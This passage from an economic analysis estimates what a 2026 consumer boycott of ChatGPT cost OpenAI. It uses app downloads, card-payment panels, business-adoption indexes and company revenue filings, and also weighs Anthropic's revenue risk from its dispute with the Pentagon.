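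Claude gained much more from the dispute than ChatGPT visibly lost. According to Lee's figures, Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on 27 February and 51% the next day, doubling in two days. Revenue from subscriptions bought inside the app rose by 28% and then 25%, or 60% in all. On 2 March Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

Claude had reached the top of Apple's US app chart two days earlier. That chart covers only Apple devices. On the Monday, Claude was still fifth in Google's store, where ChatGPT was second, according to Fortune (2026).

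Part of this rise was unrelated to the Pentagon. On 28 January Claude ranked 124th among US iPhone apps. Anthropic then ran a Super Bowl campaign about OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and on 13 February Claude entered the top ten for the first time, as 9to5Mac reported. Anthropic was also releasing new products. By 2 March Claude had 60% more active free users than at the start of the year, and four times as many daily sign-ups.

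Apptopia concluded in its March brief that Claude's success came largely from product improvements and advertising for the app, and less from support for Anthropic's stand. Its best evidence was churn, the share of users who stop using the app each month. Claude's churn fell steadily from 55% in August 2025 to 36% in February, which a single weekend of news cannot explain.

The chart positions suggest that the dispute had a considerable effect of its own. By 22 February, two weeks after the Super Bowl, Claude had dropped back out of the top 20, but six days later it was first. Its daily users then rose by 167% in March, which Apptopia's head of research called "a step function, not a trend line". Advertising and new products probably explain most of the growth up to mid-February, and the dispute probably explains much of the jump at the end of the month. How much each contributed to the growth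 in March is unclear, since many of the people who tried Claude because of the news may have stayed because they liked it.

Some new Claude users were rewarding Anthropic, some were punishing OpenAI, and many were doing both. Gemini's download figures can be used to roughly separate these motives, because Google was not part of the public dispute. Gemini's US downloads rose by 9% that weekend, compared with an average daily rise of 2% over the previous month. Apparently a few people wanted to leave ChatGPT and didn't much care whether they moved to Claude. The larger response was a buycott, in which people chose Claude to support Anthropic.

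### Card payments

Card records are better evidence than downloads because they show what people paid. Indagari, a company that analyses card transactions, examined anonymised payments by about 28 million US consumers for the news site TechCrunch. The number of new Claude subscribers rose most steeply from late January through February, according to EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026), and most of them chose the $20 plan. This period includes the Super Bowl advertisement and the public argument with the Pentagon, but only the first day of the reaction to OpenAI's agreement.

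A later analysis of the same panel found that the number of consumers paying for Claude and the revenue from them both grew by about 75% between January and mid-May. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) noted that the growth continued after a spike in sign-ups in March. The growth was therefore more than a short-lived protest, unlike the buying of Goya's products in 2020, which lasted three weeks.

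The 75% is hard to reconcile with an Anthropic spokesperson's claim in March, reported by Hwang, that Claude's paid subscriptions had already more than doubled since the start of the year. Anthropic can count subscribers worldwide, while Indagari's data cover only some American cards, and the two may have started from different weeks in January. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions* explained that Indagari's data also leave out business customers and people on the free plan, and cannot show the total number of subscribers.

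Card data from the research firm Consumer Edge also places the start of Claude's rise before the Pentagon dispute, around the end of 2025. Frommer (2026) reports in *Claude is getting consumers to spend real money on AI* that OpenAI still had about five times as many paid accounts as Anthropic in March, but OpenAI's average customer spent $22 that month and Anthropic's spent $63. A customer who moves from ChatGPT to Claude can therefore bring Anthropic more revenue than OpenAI loses, particularly if they later buy one of Claude's $100 or $200 plans.

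These reports don't include a weekly count of Americans who stopped paying for ChatGPT, which would be the most direct measure of the boycott. Card data could provide one, and Indagari's panel is about 18 times as large as the one economists used to study the Spotify boycott. A good study would compare ChatGPT's cancellations with Gemini's in the same weeks and check whether cancellations rose more in Democratic areas, where QuitGPT's complaints about Trump were most likely to persuade people.

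### How easily people switch

Many heavy chatbot users already use several chatbots, so they have a substitute for ChatGPT at hand. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 users in late 2025. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about which chatbots they had used in the past six months, 82.4% had used at least two, and the average was 2.83. Of the 14 respondents who had switched to Claude as their main chatbot, 11 came from ChatGPT.

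Awan and colleagues conclude that the costs of switching between chatbots are negligible. Their survey supports this only for enthusiasts, because they recruited mainly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks, and about four in five respondents used a chatbot daily. They also inferred switching costs from how many chatbots people used, but someone who has tried three may still keep years of conversations in one of them.

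App data show almost the opposite. Apptopia's July brief found that 86% of American users regularly used only one chatbot app in the second quarter of 2026. Apptopia counted an app only if the person opened it at least five times in a month, whereas the survey counted any active use in six months. Apptopia also measured only phone apps, so it missed people who used a second chatbot on a computer. Most ordinary users probably have one main chatbot, while most enthusiasts have more than one.

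Someone who already has a Claude account can easily drop ChatGPT, which helps a boycott, but can also use Claude more while keeping ChatGPT, which weakens it. By May the second response was more common. According to Apptopia's June brief, the share of ChatGPT's app users who also used Claude rose from 1.4% in January to 3.7% in May. The share of Claude's users who also used ChatGPT rose from 58.3% to 65.8%, when it should have fallen if Claude's new users had mostly been people who had quit ChatGPT.

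Apptopia concluded that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile users. But a month later, it found that people who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. In the other pairings it examined, people who tried a new chatbot spent more time with their old one. The drop in ChatGPT use did not necessarily reduce revenue, since subscribers pay the same $20 however much they use it.

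### Converting pledges to money

The participation counts set rough limits on what the boycott cost OpenAI. The annual loss is the number of participants who paid and then cancelled, multiplied by $240, the price of a year's Plus subscription. If all 2.5 million participants had been Plus subscribers and cancelled for a year, OpenAI would have lost $600 million.

That figure is far too high, because most ChatGPT users do not pay. On 27 February, the day of the Pentagon agreement, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* reported more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers, so about 5.6% of users had a consumer subscription. If QuitGPT's 2.5 million participants were typical users, about 140,000 of them paid, and their cancellations would have cost OpenAI about $34 million a year.

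| Participants | Annual loss if all paid | Annual loss if 5.6% paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million (all actions) | $600 million | $34 million |
| 700,000 (February count) | $168 million | $9 million |
| 17,000 (signed pledges) | $4 million | $0.2 million |

The first column fits the 17,000 people who signed a pledge better, since they said they had cancelled or would cancel a subscription. Among the millions of participants, the true paying share could be higher than 5.6%, because people who care enough about chatbots to join a boycott may be more likely to subscribe. One participant, a freelance software developer who told an interviewer that Brockman's donation was the last straw, had been paying $20 a month, according to Futurism. The share could also be lower, since many who shared a post may never have used ChatGPT. Each additional percentage point in the paying share raises the loss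 from 2.5 million participants by $6 million a year.

The loss depends just as much on how long people stayed away. If all 140,000 had resubscribed after three months, it would have been about $8 million instead of $34 million. The estimate also leaves out free users. OpenAI began testing advertisements in February, and Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reported that 17% of daily users saw them by May. The company therefore lost a little advertising revenue with each free user who left, but it also saved the computing power it would have used to answer them.

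A loss on this scale would be nearly impossible to see in OpenAI's totals. ChatGPT had about 35 million paying subscribers in July 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* (2025), and more than 50 million by late February 2026. At that rate, roughly 70,000 a day, it would have replaced 140,000 lost subscribers in two days, but 2.5 million would have taken about five weeks.

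### ChatGPT's paying subscribers, February to December

On 2 December OpenAI announced that more than 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). That total includes business plans, but Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many of the 100 million were on them. February's figure of 50 million left out more than 9 million paying business users, whom the company counted separately. With them included, the total rose from about 59 million to 100 million, or by about 70%.

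Subscriber numbers have also become a weaker guide to revenue because OpenAI introduced a cheaper plan at $8 a month. OpenAI expected this plan to help bring consumer subscribers to 122 million in 2026, according to Muppidi's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year*. Shopifreaks reported that, under the same forecast, 112 million people would be on the $8 plan and the number of $20 subscribers would fall by 80%.

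Assuming for simplicity that all 50 million subscribers in February paid $20 a month, they paid $1 billion a month in total. In the forecast, 112 million people at $8 and the remaining 10 million at $20 would pay about $1.1 billion a month. Subscribers would more than double, but total payments would rise by only about a tenth. A fall in $20 subscriptions during 2026 would not by itself be evidence of a boycott, since OpenAI expected tens of millions of people to move to the cheaper plan.

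The growth to 100 million rules out the outcome QuitGPT hoped for, in which a boycott would push OpenAI "over the edge". It does not show that the boycott had no effect, because nobody knows how many subscribers ChatGPT would have had otherwise. If all 2.5 million had been subscribers who left for good, the total without the boycott would have been about 102.5 million. OpenAI's figure of "more than 100 million" is too imprecise to reveal a difference that small.

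A loss in one country may also not show up in a worldwide total. QuitGPT's complaints were mostly about American politics, and ChatGPT's daily app users in the United States fell by 12% between January and May, while Gemini's rose by 13%. This is consistent with a lasting boycott, but ChatGPT's American users had been declining for four months before March, and Microsoft's Copilot, which had no part in the dispute, lost 60% of its daily users in the same period.

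## Company accounts: enterprise and government revenue after the boycott

Businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue and probably most of OpenAI's, so the ChatGPT boycott could have cost OpenAI far more if it had spread from consumers to employers. There is little sign that it did. About as many American businesses paid OpenAI in March 2026 as in February, and the company's revenue grew quickly that summer. Anthropic faced pressure from the government rather than consumers, and its quarterly revenue more than tripled between the start of the year and the autumn.

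### Who pays Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies' revenue figures can be earned or annualized, and the two are easy to confuse. Earned revenue is what a company took in for services delivered over a period. Annualized revenue scales a recent period up to a full year. That period can be a quarter, a month or even a single day, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times (2026) reports that OpenAI adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. When a company is growing fast, its annualized revenue is much higher than its earned revenue for that year.

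Anthropic's figures are more reliable because it published its accounts in October before selling shares to the public. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, up from $386 million in 2024, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The Indian Express (2026) reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. The second quarter accounted for $11.5 billion of this (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026), leaving about $4.8 billion for the first quarter. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion.

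Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage. In 2025 they paid about $3.8 billion, while subscriptions brought in $789 million, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). In the first half of 2026, about 80% of revenue was usage-based. According to prospectus figures collected by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, about 11,900 customers paid at least $100,000 each in the year to September and together provided 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers provided the other 26%. That 26% is a rough upper limit on the consumer share, since many of these customers must be small firms.

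Contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, NDTV Profit reported, citing the prospectus. In 2025 that would have been under $46 million. The figure may leave out what defence contractors pay to use Claude in their government work.

OpenAI is still private and publishes much less. It has told investors to expect earned revenue of $35 billion in 2026, according to Financial Times figures repeated in Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). Anthropic earned about the same amount in the 12 months to September. OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to $50 billion by the end of September.

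The consumer share of OpenAI's revenue has to be estimated. In late 2024 the company said that ChatGPT subscriptions provided most of its revenue, according to Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business* (2025), but it has sold much more to businesses since. If consumer subscriptions bring in $1 billion a month, as estimated earlier, they would provide about a third of the revenue OpenAI expects for 2026. Annualized advertising revenue had reached $3 billion by the end of November. On these rough figures, businesses probably provide more than half of the total. OpenAI does not publish its revenue from governments.

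Google and Microsoft depend far less on people who pay for a chatbot. Neither reports consumer AI subscriptions separately, but ten million people paying $20 a month would bring in $2.4 billion a year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, and Microsoft had about $280 billion in the year to June 2025, so losing that many subscribers would cost either company less than 1% of its revenue. Google also includes Gemini free in the office software it sells to businesses, so those customers have no separate AI subscription to cancel.

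### Ways a boycott could reach business customers

Employees who give up a chatbot at home may ask for a different one at work. This is the most plausible way for a consumer boycott to reduce OpenAI's business sales, because those sales grew partly out of its popularity with consumers. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the expense-management company Ramp, argued in *How did Anthropic do it?* that most people first used AI through ChatGPT and that this helped OpenAI win business customers. By February 2026, however, Anthropic was winning about 70% of its contests with OpenAI for businesses buying AI for the first time.

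Kharazian found this odd, since he considered the two companies' coding tools roughly comparable and OpenAI's was cheaper. He suggested that choosing a model might be becoming "a signal of identity", noting that the singer Katy Perry and Senator Brian Schatz had started using Claude after the backlash against OpenAI. But his figures were for February, and OpenAI did not sign with the Pentagon until the 27th, so businesses seem to have begun preferring Anthropic's brand before the boycott gained most of its support.

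The boycott is less likely to affect enterprise and government revenue through purchasing rules. Banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies require suppliers to document how they handle data, allow audits and accept legal liability, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). A contract with the Pentagon breaks none of these requirements. An American state that penalised a company for supplying the armed forces would probably face the same objection Massachusetts faced over Burma, that it was interfering with federal policy. The clearest political purchasing rule of 2026 was the Pentagon's rule against Anthropic.

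A company might also drop a supplier to protect its own reputation. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, is a useful test because it had accepted the Pentagon's terms and Musk's politics had already driven away many Tesla buyers. In October 2026, 6.3% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid SpaceXAI, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) calls this the breakout growth of the month and finds no evidence that Musk's association with the Trump administration will hold back business sales. Companies that buy software for their programmers seem to care much less about a supplier's politics than car buyers do.

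The boycott could also worry investors, which would matter to OpenAI because it had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter. OpenAI struggled to raise money late in the year. It cut a planned funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, and had still not closed the round on 1 December. Press reports quoted investors who were worried about OpenAI's finances and about competition from Anthropic, which had just gone public, but did not mention the boycott.

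### Business customers before and after March 2026

The best evidence on business customers is Ramp's monthly index, which uses corporate card and invoice payments to estimate what share of American businesses pay each AI company. It now covers more than 70,000 firms. Ramp changed its method in May 2026 to capture more spending by large companies, so figures from the old and new methods are not directly comparable. The table gives figures for October 2025 under both methods.

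| Month | Method | Paying OpenAI | Paying Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Old | 35.8% | 14.3% |
| January 2026 | Old | 35.9% | 19.5% |
| February 2026 | Old | About 35% | 24.4% |
| March 2026 | Old | 35.2% | 30.6% |
| April 2026 | Old | 32.3% | 34.4% |
| October 2025 | New | 40.6% | 16.6% |
| May 2026 | New | 39.5% | 41.0% |
| October 2026 | New | 40.6% | 44.8% |

OpenAI's share fell in January and February but hardly changed in March, the first full month after the Pentagon agreement. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) puts the January fall at 0.9 points. The February fall was initially reported as 1.5 points, the largest Ramp had recorded for any AI company. If many businesses had joined the boycott, OpenAI's share should have fallen more in March than in February.

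April is harder to explain. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that OpenAI's share fell by 2.9 points and that Anthropic overtook it for the first time. This may be a delayed reaction, because a company may let a subscription run to the end of its term or take a few weeks to approve a replacement.

The new method shows a much smaller fall. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* gives a decline of 0.1 points in May, which implies a revised April figure of 39.6%, one point below October 2025. Under the old method, OpenAI had lost 3.5 points over the same six months. Much of the apparent loss may therefore have come from customers whose payments the old method missed, for example because they had moved from card subscriptions to larger contracts. OpenAI had regained that point by October 2026, and it gained about as much in September alone, the month it released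 its well-received GPT-6 model.

Anthropic could grow without OpenAI losing customers, because many businesses pay both. In October, 40.6% of businesses paid OpenAI and 44.8% paid Anthropic, which adds up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% paid any AI company. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both, or about seven in ten of OpenAI's business customers. The same calculation for March, when 50.4% of businesses paid for AI, gives at least 15.4%, or more than four in ten of OpenAI's business customers. Most employers that adopted Claude during the year seem to have added it to the AI services they already had.

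Ramp's index records which AI companies a business pays but not how much, and it covers mainly American firms, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) points out. In Ramp's data, 1% of the businesses provide 80% of the money that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. If a few of these had moved half their work from OpenAI to Anthropic in March, OpenAI would have lost a lot of revenue, but its share in the index would have stayed the same.

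### How easily businesses can switch

Kharazian calls the cost of switching between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models "minimal". In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, he adds that the two companies' contracts are not very restrictive, based on accounts from businesses that had signed or seen them. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, also describe switching costs as low, but expect AI companies to raise them deliberately by building their products more deeply into customers' operations.

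Taboga thinks the costs of switching suppliers are already significant. A business that switches has to retest its software, rebuild connections to other programs, and reissue credentials and access permissions.

The disagreement is partly about what a business is switching. A programmer can try a rival coding tool in a day, but a bank that has connected a model to its internal systems may need months. According to *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026), software that sends each request to the most suitable model can make switching easier, though it helps less with products built around one model's features.

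Businesses switch AI providers when they have a strong enough financial reason. Taboga cites Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, the share going to closed models from the four leading American companies fell from 62% in January 2026 to 23% in July. OpenRouter's users can switch more easily than most businesses, so the fall probably overstates how readily customers in general switch.

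Companies still rarely replace a provider entirely. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that only 11% of teams changed provider in a year, while the share of large companies using at least three families of models rose from 68% to 81%. JPMorgan built an internal portal for more than 200,000 employees that can switch between outside models, because it did not want "to be beholden to any one model provider". Goldman Sachs designed its assistant in a similar way for the same reason.

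This flexibility both helps and hinders a boycott. A company with several suppliers can reduce its use of OpenAI without disrupting its work, but it also has no need to break with OpenAI publicly. Many businesses could have left OpenAI cheaply in the spring of 2026, so the fact that most stayed suggests that they did not want to leave.

### The boycott and the Pentagon contracts in dollars

OpenAI's direct income from the Pentagon also looks small beside its total revenue. In June 2025, the Pentagon announced the company's first contract, worth up to $200 million and expected to end in July 2026. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million when it signed, and may have committed much more later. The extracts OpenAI published from the February 2026 agreement do not include a price.

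The table compares these sums with the estimated cost of the boycott, using OpenAI's expected revenue of $35 billion for 2026.

| Item | Amount | Share of expected 2026 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Boycott, if 5.6% of the 2.5 million participants paid and cancelled for a year | $34 million | 0.1% |
| Boycott, if all 2.5 million paid and cancelled for a year | $600 million | 1.7% |
| 2025 Pentagon contract, ceiling | $200 million | 0.6% |
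| 2025 Pentagon contract, committed at signing | $2 million | Under 0.01% |

The more realistic estimate of what the boycott cost OpenAI is about a sixth of the Pentagon contract's ceiling but 17 times the amount committed at signing. Neither the loss nor the contract is large enough to decide the company's strategy. If OpenAI wanted the Pentagon's business for financial reasons, it probably hoped to win later contracts or to stay on good terms with a government that could damage its other sales.

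One large business customer can be worth far more than either. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. That is an average of about $1.7 billion each, roughly 50 times the realistic estimate of what the boycott cost OpenAI in a year. Many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their spending or leave at any time. A campaign that persuaded one customer of that size to leave would do more financial damage than millions of pledges, but no campaign is known to have done so.

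### What Anthropic said the government could cost it

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon put much more revenue at risk than the consumer boycott did at OpenAI. In its 9 March complaint, the company said that the government was already cancelling contracts and that private contracts were in doubt, putting "hundreds of millions of dollars" at near-term risk (Fortune (2026)).

Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, gave larger figures in a court filing. He said hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from Defense Department work alone were at risk, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Across the whole business, he said, the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". He warned that the damage would be almost impossible to reverse if the actions stood.

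The estimate for defence work is surprisingly high for a company that gets less than 1% of its revenue from government contracts. Rao may have included contractors that use Claude in Pentagon projects, and he was projecting sales for a year of very fast growth. Anthropic also had a reason to emphasise the danger, because it had to show that it would suffer serious harm without the emergency order it was requesting.

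The range is wide because it was uncertain how customers would react. Rao's companywide figure allowed for the possibility that some would take a "maximal reading" of the government's position, following Hegseth's original post and stopping all business with Anthropic. Microsoft, which used Anthropic's products in services for the Pentagon, told the court that contractors faced urgent compliance costs, S&P Global reported.

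Most customers did not interpret the designation in the broadest way. In March, the month it was formally made, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by more than six percentage points, a record monthly gain. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026) concludes that businesses "shrugged it off". Anthropic's revenue rose by about 140% from the first quarter to the second.

This growth does not prove that Rao was wrong. He was describing what could happen if the government's actions stood, but the formal letter was narrower than Hegseth's post, and a judge temporarily blocked one of the two designations within weeks. Anthropic may also have lost sales that its growth concealed. Losing $2 billion in sales, for example, would have been about 6% of the $33 billion it earned in nine months.

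Kharazian wrote in March that Anthropic was turning away revenue because it lacked computing power. If so, other customers could have used the capacity freed by any defence contractor that left, and the designation would have cost Anthropic little revenue in the short term. Once Anthropic had capacity to spare, losing a contractor would reduce its revenue.

By the autumn, Anthropic was still warning investors in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" from President Trump's order and the designation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies routinely list such risks, and SpaceX gave a similar warning about its own government work, but Anthropic also said that official hostility could affect its commercial customers, partners and investors.

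In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic disabled them for every customer to comply. The department later lifted the restrictions. Unlike the Pentagon's designation, this measure immediately affected people and businesses that had nothing to do with defence.

Anthropic's growth slowed to about 45% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to competition from OpenAI, customers' dislike of several Claude models and concerns about data retention, and does not mention the designation. Investors still bought $81 billion of Anthropic shares in November, and by 3 December the price was 45% above the offer price, after briefly falling below it.

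### OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn

OpenAI's growth also stalled, later and more sharply. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the main cause was GPT-6.2's weak debut. Forlini reports that some early testers disliked the model and preferred Anthropic's for coding, and that a new Google model was gaining users.

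GPT-6.2 came out in November, so if revenue was already flat in October, something else must have held it back. Falling prices are a likely cause. The average price Ramp's customers paid to process a given amount of text with AI models fell by 21% in a month. They used more AI, but their spending on usage in October grew by only 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic.

The flat revenue is hard to explain as a delayed effect of the boycott, which peaked in March. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew by more than 70% in the third quarter, so it was at most about $29 billion at the end of June. It then rose by some $20 billion over the summer before it stopped growing. The shortfall also affected revenue from both consumers and businesses, while the boycott had mainly involved consumers.

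If the boycott had a lasting cost, it would appear as slightly lower revenue from March onwards, not as a sudden halt in the autumn. OpenAI has not published the monthly figures needed to detect such a drop. It plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, and its prospectus will probably include earned revenue for each quarter of 2026, but those figures would reveal the boycott's effect only if it was large.
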